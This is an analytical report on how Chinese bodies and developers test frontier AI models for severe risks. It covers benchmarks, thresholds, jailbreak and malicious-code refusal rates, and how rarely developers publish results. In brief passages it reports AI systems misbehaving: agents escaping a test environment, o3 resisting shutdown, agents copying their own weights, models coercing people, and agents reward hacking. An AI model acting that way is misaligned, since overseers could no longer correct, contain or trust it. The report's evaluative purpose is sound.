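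PACEbench may share that second weakness. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of success each time it tries a task. With five independent attempts, it would pass 41 percent of the time, but an attacker who let it try 50 times would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. PACEbench also counts a refusal as a failure, because the score depends only on whether the model retrieves the hidden text. A low score can therefore mean that the model cannot carry out the attack or that it refused to, and refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model.

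The results could also overstate the models' abilities. The security flaws that the team names in them date from 2021 to 2024, so the models may have seen solutions during training. Capture-the-flag puzzles also measure only indirectly how much a model helps a human attacker. A direct test would give the same task to people with and without the model and compare how they did.

On balance, the test works well for comparing models of the same date but is a poor way to establish that any of them is harmless. Its conclusions also go out of date quickly, so the all-green cyber result of July 2025 can't be applied to the models people download now. In February 2026 the team wrote that getting past hardened defences was beyond the state of the art. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August that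 several models had crossed a key threshold on the group's separate monitoring platform.

For mitigation, the team has one agent attack a piece of software and report how it got in, and another repair the flaw. A repair counts as a true success only if the attack then fails and the software still works, so taking a website offline is not enough. This makes the software safer, but it doesn't reduce the risk of publishing the attacking model.

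### A lower threshold for open weights

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should cross a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They distinguish four groups of potential users, namely ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. A company that hosts its model can try to keep some of these groups out, but publishing the weights gives all of them access and lets them build on each other's work. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model, which ordinary users can then download.

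A developer should therefore measure the greatest capability that anyone could get out of the weights. Asking the released model questions and recording its answers gives only a lower bound on that capability. The developer should also attack its own model before release, by retraining it for harmful purposes or editing it directly, and then measure what it can do. Tse and colleagues call such worst-case tests necessary, and they also want a new test whenever the training data, tools, architecture or form of release changes materially.

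The Shanghai framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be. It recommends that developers set it through an overall judgement, weighing the environment, the threat sources and the capability together against society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of testing each factor separately. This approach reflects how little anyone can measure, but two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

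Resilience can also raise the threshold. Open weights help defenders, who can run the model on their own computers to search for flaws. The largest models also need so much computing power that few criminals could retrain them. Tse and colleagues accept both points but leave open whether defenders will adapt faster than attackers gain access.

The Shanghai framework also proposes judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the risk from existing tools. A model much less capable than the leading closed models would need only light checks. This spares small developers a lot of unnecessary work, but the framework acknowledges that small increases in risk can add up without any single release looking alarming. If ten releases in a row each raised the chance of a serious incident by 5 percent, the total increase would be 63 percent. The framework therefore proposes periodic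 reviews of whether the threshold has shifted.

The Shanghai framework deliberately leaves loss of control off its list of risks. The stated reason is that there is no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed release does, and the framework promises to add it if evidence appears. This is the least convincing part of the document. An agent running on an open-weight model already has access to the file it would need to copy itself, as the agents in the Fudan experiments did, while an agent on a closed model would first have to steal it. The developer of a closed model can also switch off its own servers. These differences don't prove that open weights have made loss of control more likely, but they are reason enough to test for it.

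Their review of safeguards is more pessimistic. Methods that make a model "forget" dangerous knowledge tend to hide it rather than remove it, and researchers have undone the effects of leading methods by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. This adds to doubts about the claim of irreversible removal from Peking University and Tsinghua. TC260 also recommends filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which resisted hostile retraining much better in recent studies.

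### The 45-degree line

Both practice papers take their guiding idea from the "AI-45° Law", a slogan that Zhou Bowen popularised. On a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other, a model that improves equally in both follows a 45° line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), by Yang and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of the idea.

The proposal attributes the imbalance to safety methods that exist but remain scattered. It sorts them into a ladder and defines five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. A company that skipped tests to meet a launch date would also fall below the line, so the chart doesn't show whether the field lacks safety methods or a company has them and doesn't use them.

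It is a "law" only in the sense of a rule to follow. The paper leaves empirical validation to future work, and the angle depends on how changes in safety and capability are measured. Suppose a new model's capability score rises from 60 to 80, and the share of dangerous requests it refuses rises from 90 to 95 percent. Counted in points, safety rose by 5 and capability by 20, an angle of only 14 degrees, which is far below the line. But the model now fails half as often as before, while its capability score has grown by a third, which would put it comfortably above the line.

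The angle is only meaningful if the two axes share a unit, and one candidate is expected harm. If f is the share of misuse attempts that get past the safeguards and d is the damage a successful attempt can do, the expected harm per attempt is f × d. When a more capable model doubles d, the developer has to halve f to keep expected harm constant. On this definition, "45 degrees" would mean that expected harm doesn't rise. For open weights, f approaches 1 for anyone able to strip out the safeguards, so refusal training can't keep the model on the line. The developer would have to lower d instead, for instance by filtering the training data.

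Nobody has good estimates of d. Researchers can measure something close to f by running the same dangerous task on a model with safeguards and on one without. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between the two widens as models grow.

The laboratory came closest to measuring both axes in July 2025, when its paper scored the 18 models on 12 capability benchmarks, including coding and mathematics, as well as on the risk tests. Newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. These results fit the idea of a growing imbalance only loosely, because more capable models tend to look less safe on tests that count successful attacks, whether or not their developers put less effort into safeguards.

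### Has any developer adopted it?

According to a Tsinghua University web page that lists the paper by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), unnamed international AI safety institutions have adopted the work. AI45Lab, the laboratory's site for its safety documents, also has a report with recommendations for deployment, but the company that owns a model doesn't have to follow them.

Chinese developers had published little of this kind themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a policy for severe risks, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but no Chinese company. The list contains policies from 2025, so it may miss later ones. A November comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) likewise lists frameworks for five American developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

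The practice papers have several features of a rigorous test. They state the threats clearly, publish enough of the method for a reader to catch the errors in the tables, and come from a laboratory independent of the companies whose models it tested. However, neither paper includes the laboratory's own InternLM models, so the laboratory has not held its own products to the same published standard.

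The biggest weakness is timing. Both papers tested models that were already available, so no result could have stopped a release. The framework's first version and its first results also came out in the same month, so outsiders can't confirm that the lines were set before the models were scored.

Z.ai is the developer most closely connected to the framework. Its staff helped write the open-weight version, which presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example of good practice. According to that account, whose source is Z.ai's own statement on social media, vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the weights came last. The document came out three months after the release and doesn't specify which zone GLM-5.3 was in or what test result would have stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights.

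## Tests by other Chinese bodies

Two Chinese bodies besides Shanghai AI Laboratory rate models for risk. CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, has tested models in rounds since April 2024 but rarely names the models in its results. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the Shanghai framework, launched a public monitoring platform in late 2025. Concordia names the models it scores, but it has no regulatory role and less contact with developers than CAICT.

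### CAICT's rounds since 2024

CAICT runs its AI Safety Benchmark with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association that helps to bring companies into the tests. The subject has changed from round to round:

- April 2024: a broad first set, with topics such as a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity"
- Fourth quarter of 2024: nine models that handle images as well as text, and seven language models, against attacks such as prompt injection (instructions slipped into a model's input)
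- First quarter of 2025: hallucination, meaning invented facts, and nothing else
- July 2025: the safety of 15 coding models
- June and July 2026: a new round in five categories, for which companies register the products they want assessed

The details of the early rounds come from ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a mid-2025 review by Jeff Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI. He found CAICT's benchmark by far the most regular of the three Chinese safety benchmarks he checked, but thought its scope was shrinking. He later withdrew the claim about scope because he had missed the coding tests. Most customers and foreign regulators would probably also miss a round that a specialist who follows CAICT closely overlooked.

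Only part of the 2026 round concerns models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* highlights tests of coding models, AI smartphones, platforms for developing large models, and agents that automate security work. Another test measures the "autonomy rate" of AI coding. If that means how much work a system finishes without a person, it could help track severe risks, though companies could also use the figure in marketing. CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards.

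The subject of the tests keeps changing from round to round, so the results can't show whether Chinese models are getting safer. A model tested for invented facts in spring and another tested for malware in summer have no score in common. In its January 2026 report, CAICT acknowledges more broadly that the industry has no authoritative shared system for testing model safety and that results from different institutions are hard to compare.

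The same report describes the benchmark as covering content safety, data security and ethics, and as useful for staying within compliance limits. Its examples of tests for dangerous-capability thresholds come from American companies and the American evaluator METR. CAICT thus places its own benchmark mainly among the content-safety tests.

Hallucination has received a lot of attention. All 15 models in one set of results had a hallucination rate above 10 percent, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, and CAICT puts the rate for multimodal models above 30 percent. An invented fact can do harm in a hospital. But a lower hallucination rate could even mean a higher severe risk, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is also more useful to an attacker.

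Other results show how much CAICT includes under anquan. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which an assessor who reads only the final answers would miss. CAICT also reported that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 percent under attack. Without the starting rate, this tripling could mean a rise from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60.

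Unlike most of the tested models, R1 is named. CAICT probably withholds most names because it needs companies to take part, and a company that expected bad publicity might not register. Companies that do well get certificates they can advertise. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since developers may be more willing to submit a weak model if it won't be named publicly, and CAICT's parent ministry can presumably find out the names. But customers choosing between models can't tell which of the unnamed ones did badly.

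### Coding models and cyber misuse

The July 2025 round of tests is CAICT's most important contribution on severe risks. It covered 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. It did not publish the full results until 24 November.

The tally doesn't break down the grades by company, but the totals limit the possibilities. Eleven of the 15 models were at medium or high risk. Only six of the 15 came from Zhipu and DeepSeek, so at least five of the eleven were Alibaba's. Only four models were rated below medium risk, so at least two of the six from Zhipu and DeepSeek were at medium or high risk.

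CAICT tested the models on three kinds of task. AI Safety in China reports these results:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes |
| The same, under advanced prompt attacks | Models refused less than 40% of the time |
| Rewriting existing code for a malicious purpose | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
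| Explaining code in words | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

If the 9.5 percent applies to every attempt and the attempts are independent, a non-expert who tried seven times would have about an even chance of getting at least one ready-to-use harmful program (1 − 0.905⁷ ≈ 0.50).

The refusal rates are far below the 95 percent that the filing standard requires. But that threshold applies to a different set of questions, so these rates don't show that any of the models should have failed its filing.

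Shanghai AI Laboratory's all-green cyberattack result from the same month is compatible with these figures, because a model that cannot carry out an attack can still write useful code for one. The laboratory tested whether a model could break into computers, while CAICT tested whether a beginner could get malicious code from it.

CAICT's grades are harder to interpret than the figures behind them. The tests also covered malfunctions such as faulty code and hallucination, so a model graded high-risk might be dangerous in an attacker's hands, unreliable for an honest programmer, or both. The tests apparently did not compare the non-experts' results with what the same people could have done with a search engine, so the refusal rates are stronger evidence than the attack rates of how much the models themselves add to the danger.

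CAICT's priorities help explain why it has done much less on other severe risks. Its November report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It gives loss of control "medium-low" priority because the harm, though it would be very severe, is unlikely soon. AI Safety in China found it surprising that the report leaves out biological and nuclear misuse, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), has stressed such risks in public.

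CAICT did not test for loss of control, which makes the low estimate for that risk less persuasive. The examples in its January report of models that resist shutdown or coerce people come from experiments on American models. In one experiment, by the American group Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Chinese models might do these things more often or less often.

### Concordia AI's risk index

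Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers all the areas that CAICT has largely left out. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked models from 15 leading developers in China and abroad for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score. The first reflects how well the model does on tasks that could be dangerous, and the second how well it refuses, resists manipulation or stays honest. The two scores combine into a Risk Index. Concordia's launch post, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, gives these results for individual benchmarks:

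| Benchmark | What it measures | Result in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful in cyberattacks | Top score up from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting vulnerabilities | Top score up from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag challenges | Top score up from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding faults in laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
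| LAB-Bench-SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, humans 79 |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused more than 80% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology questions | 15% of models refused more than 80% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry questions | 30% of models refused more than 80% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 |
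| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, 30% of models below 50 |

The two biology refusal tests give very different impressions of the same field, so a model's Safety Score depends heavily on which of them Concordia includes and how it weights them. The only loss-of-control test in the post is MASK, which measures honesty. Concordia calls honesty a proxy because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. An honest model could still do damage, though, by pursuing a badly specified goal.

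The post contains no formula for the index, so it isn't possible to reproduce a model's official value from it. A simple stand-in still shows how an index of this kind behaves. Let C be the Capability Score and S the Safety Score, both out of 100, and multiply the capability by the share of safety that is missing:

R = C × (1 − S/100)

GPT-5 in its high setting scored 71.5 on SeqQA, a biology test, and the GPT family scored above 80 on StrongReject. If the index used only these two tests and multiplied the SeqQA score by the fraction of StrongReject points missed, GPT-5's value would be below 71.5 × 0.20 = 14.3. A model with the same SeqQA score but only 60 on StrongReject would reach 28.6, more than twice GPT-5's value. The real index uses more tests and may combine them differently.

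Concordia also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of these are reasoning models, which were much more capable than other models but about as safe. This finding is more robust than an index value because it doesn't depend on how the formula weights capability and safety.

In the year before the first report, the highest index value on record rose by 31 percent in cyber offence, 38 percent in biology, 17 percent in chemistry and 50 percent in loss of control. These figures describe the worst case, because a record cannot fall and a single careless developer can set it. Trends for individual developers are more informative. The indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. Those of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the three misuse areas, while the index of Tencent's Hunyuan rose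 steeply in biology. The sharp increase in loss-of-control risk came from Grok, an American model.

Concordia found open-weight and proprietary models generally similar in capability and safety, except that open-weight models had notably lower scores in biology. If someone downloads a model and removes its safeguards, the Safety Score no longer applies to that copy. In the stand-in formula, S falls to 0 and R rises to C. Two models with the same index can therefore present very different risks if only one has open weights.

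### A change in the models or in the method?

The next reports seem to reach different conclusions. Concordia AI released its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May. Its main finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. On 19 July it launched version 2.0 of the platform, and on 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

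The first-quarter split is plausible. A developer can use familiar methods to train a model to refuse questions about pathogens or malware, then count the refusals. It is much harder to train a model to be honest when nobody knows the right answer, or to accept interruption during a long task.

The severalfold rise could be due to much more capable new models, weaker safeguards in some of them, or harder tests or a different formula in version 2.0. The first report's results make it unlikely that capability explains the whole rise, at least on the original scale. The top scores on the three cyber benchmarks averaged 73.2, so perfect scores on all three would raise that average by only 37 percent. Capability alone could have tripled the stand-in index only if the previous record holder's Capability Score had been 33 or less.

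Falling safety could have a larger effect. If a model's Safety Score drops from 95 to 85, its shortfall from 100 triples, and so does R. Concordia had reported less than three months earlier that misuse safeguards were improving, but falling safety remains a possible explanation because one new model with poor safeguards could have set a record while the rest improved.

A change of method probably accounts for a good part of the rise, but the rise can still reflect real progress. A test stops measuring progress when models score near the top, so a harder test can show gains that the old one could not. GLM-5.3's gain on ExploitBench, for example, would barely have shown on a test where its predecessor already scored 90 percent.

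Scoring the same models under both versions would separate the two effects. For example, if last year's riskiest model had an index of 10 under the old method and 20 under the new one, and this year's riskiest model had an index of 60 under the new method, the reported index would rise sixfold. The change in method would account for a doubling and the change in models for a tripling. Even a few such overlapping scores would make Concordia's claim much easier to use.

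A model can also cross a threshold on a combined index without becoming more capable. Suppose the threshold in the stand-in formula were 20. A model with C = 80 and S = 70 would exceed it with a score of 24, while a stronger model with C = 90 and S = 80 would stay below it at 18. If both had open weights and someone removed their safeguards, the second would be more dangerous. Crossing the threshold is therefore a good reason to examine a model's two scores separately. It doesn't by itself show that the model can carry out a particular attack, which is what crossing a yellow or red line in the Shanghai framework is supposed to indicate.

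### The ministry's benchmark and the ones that lapsed

The industry ministry began building another benchmark in July 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which the ministry leads, was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The notice appeared on Monday 13 July and applications were due on Tuesday, which would have favoured applicants who already knew about the project.

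The planned benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight to look for hallucinations, data leaks and vulnerability to jailbreaks. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same number as the national standard for generative AI services. This is probably not a coincidence, especially since the centre wants to help companies comply. Developers currently write their own questions for the content-safety tests, so if the list of risks is the same, the benchmark could make those tests more uniform and harder to game. It would do little to measure skill at cyberattacks or biology.

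The centre said it started because current frameworks were inadequate. CAICT, which belongs to the same ministry, had made a similar complaint six months earlier. A second benchmark could become the common standard that both want, or it could add another set of scores that can't be compared with the others. No single institution has a clear mandate to choose the standard. The Carnegie Endowment observes that setting up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a network meant the government didn't have to choose between existing institutions.

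Chinese groups have launched safety benchmarks without maintaining them for long. SuperCLUE, a leading benchmarking group, published SuperCLUE-Safety in September 2023 and last added models to it in January 2024, though it kept updating its other benchmarks about every week. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan released FLAMES in November 2023 and last updated the benchmark's code page that December. Its public leaderboard still showed the original results in mid-2025.

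Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh. SuperCLUE had published a separate security benchmark in December 2024 with an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and developers can run old benchmarks on their own models. But public test questions become less reliable with time, because the questions and answers may end up in training data. A good score on FLAMES today could mean that a model is safer, or only that it was trained on the benchmark's questions and answers.

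*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for evaluating frontier risks. Zeng Yi is the last of its 21 authors. The benchmark will be much more useful for judging models if the group is still adding new models in 2028.

### How independent the tests are

None of the companies owns CAICT or Concordia, so both are more independent than a developer's own safety team. But it isn't clear who pays for the testing rounds at CAICT, a state institute, and CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their guidance and support in its January report. The four people who wrote the report have ties to CAICT, the industry alliance and two ministries. Such close contact helps the testers understand the products, but it makes it awkward to publish a named company's bad grade.

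Concordia has commercial ties to at least one company it rates. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The fee didn't depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to veto the findings. Those terms remove the most obvious incentive to favour the client, though a tester may still hope for another contract. Z.ai staff also helped Concordia write the open-weight framework. The platform names the models it tests, so readers can partly check for favouritism by running the same public benchmarks and comparing the results.

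The choice of models matters almost as much as the money. Companies that register for CAICT's tests can enter a strong model and withhold a weak one, which makes the average result look better than the industry as a whole. Concordia tracks leading developers whether or not they apply, so its sample represents the market better. The July 2025 coding round was less prone to this problem than most, because anyone can test an open-source model without its maker's permission.

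Both bodies mostly test models that are already on the market. CAICT's 2026 round took place in June and July, before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. A test scheduled by date rather than by model launch can't routinely delay a release, however bad the result. The two high-risk coding models of 2025 were already open source when CAICT graded them.

No bad result from CAICT or Concordia is known to have stopped a launch, and neither body has the authority to stop one. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan explained that China also doesn't require regular red-teaming of frontier models. Instead, it relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report to the government in time. A developer could have delayed a model after a poor score without outsiders knowing.

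Zhou Hui (周辉), a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has called for a law that would give the State Council a new power to suspend the development or deployment of AI systems with extreme risks, under strict criteria to prevent abuse. Officials would then need pre-release test results they trusted enough to act on.

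## What developers disclose about their own tests

Developers hold most of the pre-release results that officials would need for such a decision, but they publish very few of them. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, released a review of 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. It found a published safety result for only 31 of the models, or 3.6 percent, according to The Indian Express.

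### Counting 857 releases

SemiAnalysis recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. It then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that a result had to be a number or a substantive conclusion about that particular model. It could concern harmful output, attempts to get round safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had trained the model to be safe, or had evaluated it, didn't count.

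| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Neither a matching result nor "no disclosure" | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The second and third rows follow from the other figures by subtraction. Developers released 22 of the 31 models with a result before publishing that result. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, obscures this timing when she writes that 3.6 percent of releases were "accompanied" by a safety report. At launch, 1.1 percent of releases had a published result, and a single refusal score would have been enough for a release to be counted.

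The press coverage doesn't explain the 13 releases in the third row. They may have had a safety statement too vague to count, or a result that SemiAnalysis couldn't tie to one model. Adding all 13 to the 31 would raise the share to only 5.1 percent.

The denominator matters much more. Nine companies released 857 models in under six years, or about 17 per company per year. No company launches flagships that often, so most of the 857 are probably smaller sizes, specialised versions and updates. SemiAnalysis didn't extend a flagship's result to these variants. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published a thorough report on only the largest would therefore score 10 percent, while one that released a single model and reported only a toxicity score would get 100 percent.

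SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the companies' percentages as a safety ranking, because they name and count their versions differently. The strict rule is still defensible because a result for one version can be a bad guide to the next, as GLM-5.3's jump in cyberattack skill showed. But a small model that can do little harm needs less testing than a flagship.

If one release in ten was a flagship and all 31 results belonged to flagships, about 36 percent of flagships would have a published result, and about 10 percent would have had one at launch. Excluding the 116 research models changes the share much less. Even if all 31 results belonged to the 741 models meant for products, 4.2 percent of those models would have a published result.

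However, SemiAnalysis counted tests of toxicity and privacy as results, and these do not measure risks from cyberattacks or biological weapons, so the number of releases with a published result on severe risks is probably well below 31. The count also hides any recent improvement, because it covers a long period and gives a chatbot from 2021 the same weight as a flagship model from 2026.

The biggest gap is that there is no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major launches, but they also release small and specialised versions, and nobody has counted those in the same way. The 3.6 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how far behind Chinese companies are.

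A second SemiAnalysis finding suits that comparison better. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Minor variants can't distort this finding, because a single flagship model with all three kinds of test would have disproved it.

### Unpublished or untested?

Many of the models in the 813 releases without a disclosure were almost certainly tested. SemiAnalysis measured what companies published, and Baptista lists this among the main points of the Reuters report in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. Any of these models that powered a public chatbot in mainland China after August 2023 should have gone through the content-safety assessment for filing, and the CAC doesn't publish those scores.

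No such legal duty exists for severe risks, so a reader has to decide how much to infer from a developer's silence. That depends on how often developers who test also publish. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a developer tested its model for severe risks. If developers who run such tests publish the results one time in five, finding no results lowers that estimate only to 44 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.9). If they publish nine times in ten, it falls to 9 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.55). Silence from a company that normally issues a system card is therefore much stronger evidence that it did not test than silence from one that never has. As more Chinese developers publish, silence from the rest will become more informative.

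Pressure to launch quickly is one possible reason developers publish so little, but it explains late results much better than missing ones. The 22 late results fit this explanation, since a team that finishes its tests on the day of the launch may need weeks to write them up. A company that released a model in 2023, though, has had three years to publish its scores. If it was too busy with the next model, publication must have been a very low priority.

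A better explanation may be that the companies see the regulator as the audience for their tests. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of that summer's World AI Conference, concludes that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. A company with that attitude would send its results to the regulator and see little reason to show them to anyone else. It would also have little reason to test for biological misuse, which the regulator doesn't ask about.

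Several people at the conference told Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power can undermine safety. This is plausible, since long agent tests use the same scarce chips as training and serving customers. The argument also suits companies that want the restrictions lifted. But a chip shortage doesn't explain why a developer would withhold results it already has, because publishing them requires no additional chips.

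Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. For example, a full account of how a model helped build a cyberattack would be useful to attackers. But a developer could still publish the score, the threshold and a description of the method without the exploit.

### DeepSeek's tests

DeepSeek's public document about its models and training describes safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal systems for managing risk. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* adds that the company claims to do this testing throughout development. DeepSeek advises people who build agents to restrict the agents' permissions, isolate complex tasks and require human approval for significant operations. The company's claims may be true, but none of this would count as a disclosure under SemiAnalysis's definition, because it gives no result for a named model.

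A September 2025 press account reported that DeepSeek had privately evaluated its models for severe risks. If so, the company did not publish the results, and outsiders could not check them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a proposal for Chinese safety rules, criticises DeepSeek for releasing the weights of its V3.2 model without any "documented" safety testing. Both accounts could be true, since a private test leaves no public document, but in either case people who download V3.2 have no safety test results to read.

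DeepSeek included safety tests in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model, though people had been able to download R1 since January. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a finding from the company's technical papers that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, had a success rate up to three times higher against DeepSeek's model than against equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

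"Up to" means this is the worst comparison, and the ratio alone doesn't show how often the attacks worked. Still, a company has little reason to invent an unfavorable comparison, so the figure is more credible than most self-reported scores. It is also useful to customers, who could add further safeguards because of it.

DeepSeek claims that a "risk control system" resolved the weakness. Lingua Sinica doubts this because its writers easily got dangerous instructions out of R1 on DeepSeek's own website, where the system was presumably running. Even a perfect system on the website would not protect downloaded copies of R1, so the test result without the system matters more.

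The company took its most important step in 2026, when it commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4 Pro model. According to Thorbecke, the question was whether the model could escape human control. Paying an outside group to examine this was a large change for a company that had apparently kept its severe-risk testing private. The assessment deserves more weight than an internal test because the contract left Concordia free to report a bad result.

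But DeepSeek chose which model to submit. A developer can commission an assessment of a model it expects to do well and leave a riskier one alone. The assessment's title also refers to one dated version, V4 Pro 0813, so its findings may not apply to later models or to smaller ones in the same family. V4.1 Flash came out in October. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested it separately, without funding or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

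DeepSeek has also worked on reducing reward hacking by agents, and Concordia AI featured this work in its 15 October newsletter. Like the academic safeguards, the work is a method rather than a test result for any released model.

### The promises of December 2024

DeepSeek was also among the 17 companies that signed the AI safety commitments of December 2024. According to China Media Project, the signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei, the internet security company Qihoo 360 and a subsidiary of ByteDance. At least five of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count had therefore signed, directly or through a subsidiary. The signatories published the text in Chinese and English, which suggests they wanted foreigners to read it.

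It is hard to tell whether the signatories have done the testing they proposed, because a company can test without disclosing it. The filing assessment alone might satisfy a generous reading of the promise, and the law already required this assessment from signatories that offered a chatbot to the public.

There is little public evidence that developers do more than the legal minimum. DeepSeek released V3.2 after signing the December 2024 pledge, apparently with no documented safety test. SemiAnalysis's total of 31 results combines the years before the pledge with the 21 months after it, so it can't show whether signing changed anyone's behaviour. But SemiAnalysis also recorded every model's launch date, so it could compare the share of signatories' flagship models with a published result before and after the pledge. If that share hardly changed, the pledge probably had little effect on disclosure.

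Such promises would be easier to check if developers published safety policies, committing in advance to particular tests and saying what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* found that none of the leading Chinese companies had such a policy, which agrees with comparisons by METR and the Future of Life Institute. Existing company principles are much looser. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team lists reliability, safety, privacy protection and human oversight, and Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations, but both are too general for an outsider to tell whether the company has broken them.

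*Emergency Response Measures* argues that China's government already has the tools to make such policies compulsory, and that the policies would be a reasonable way to carry out the Communist Party's stated goals for AI. Requiring disclosure would remove one reason companies withhold results, since the first to publish a bad one may lose customers to rivals that publish nothing.

### What changed in late 2026

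By the end of 2026, several developers had begun to disclose more. Thorbecke lists five examples, including the DeepSeek assessment and steps by Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba to limit or delay access to particular models. The most substantial document on her list is Tencent's 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, which includes third-party evaluations of frontier risks. She calls Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to publish such a card.

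Thorbecke attributes the change to the debate abroad and to growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. A company that expects compulsory testing has good reason to practise first and to show that voluntary measures can work. Thorbecke chose her examples because they were encouraging, so they don't show that disclosure has become normal. Repeating the SemiAnalysis count wouldn't show whether it has either, because one more release with a system card would only raise the total from 31 of 857 to 32 of 858, or 3.7 percent. It would be more useful to measure the share of new flagship models that come with published tests for severe risks.

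ByteDance's reported reorganisation is harder to interpret. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a new top-level department that would rank alongside Seed, Flow and Douyin. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Concordia's newsletter also mentioned a new ByteDance safety department in October, probably the same one.

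The work that TechNode lists is mostly finding, cleaning and artificially generating data and checking its quality, and the department grew out of a global data team from 2023. Better data can make a model safer, particularly if developers remove dangerous material before training, but improving data is not the same as testing the finished model. A top-level department may have the standing to argue for delaying a launch, which a small team inside a product division often lacks, but a company can create one without publishing any results.

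### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent released an open-source preview of Hy4 in August 2026 and the full version in November. In its August announcement, Tencent presented the preview as a way to use feedback from real customers before the official release. This method makes sense for finding ordinary faults, but it works less well for severe risks because the people giving feedback already have the weights.

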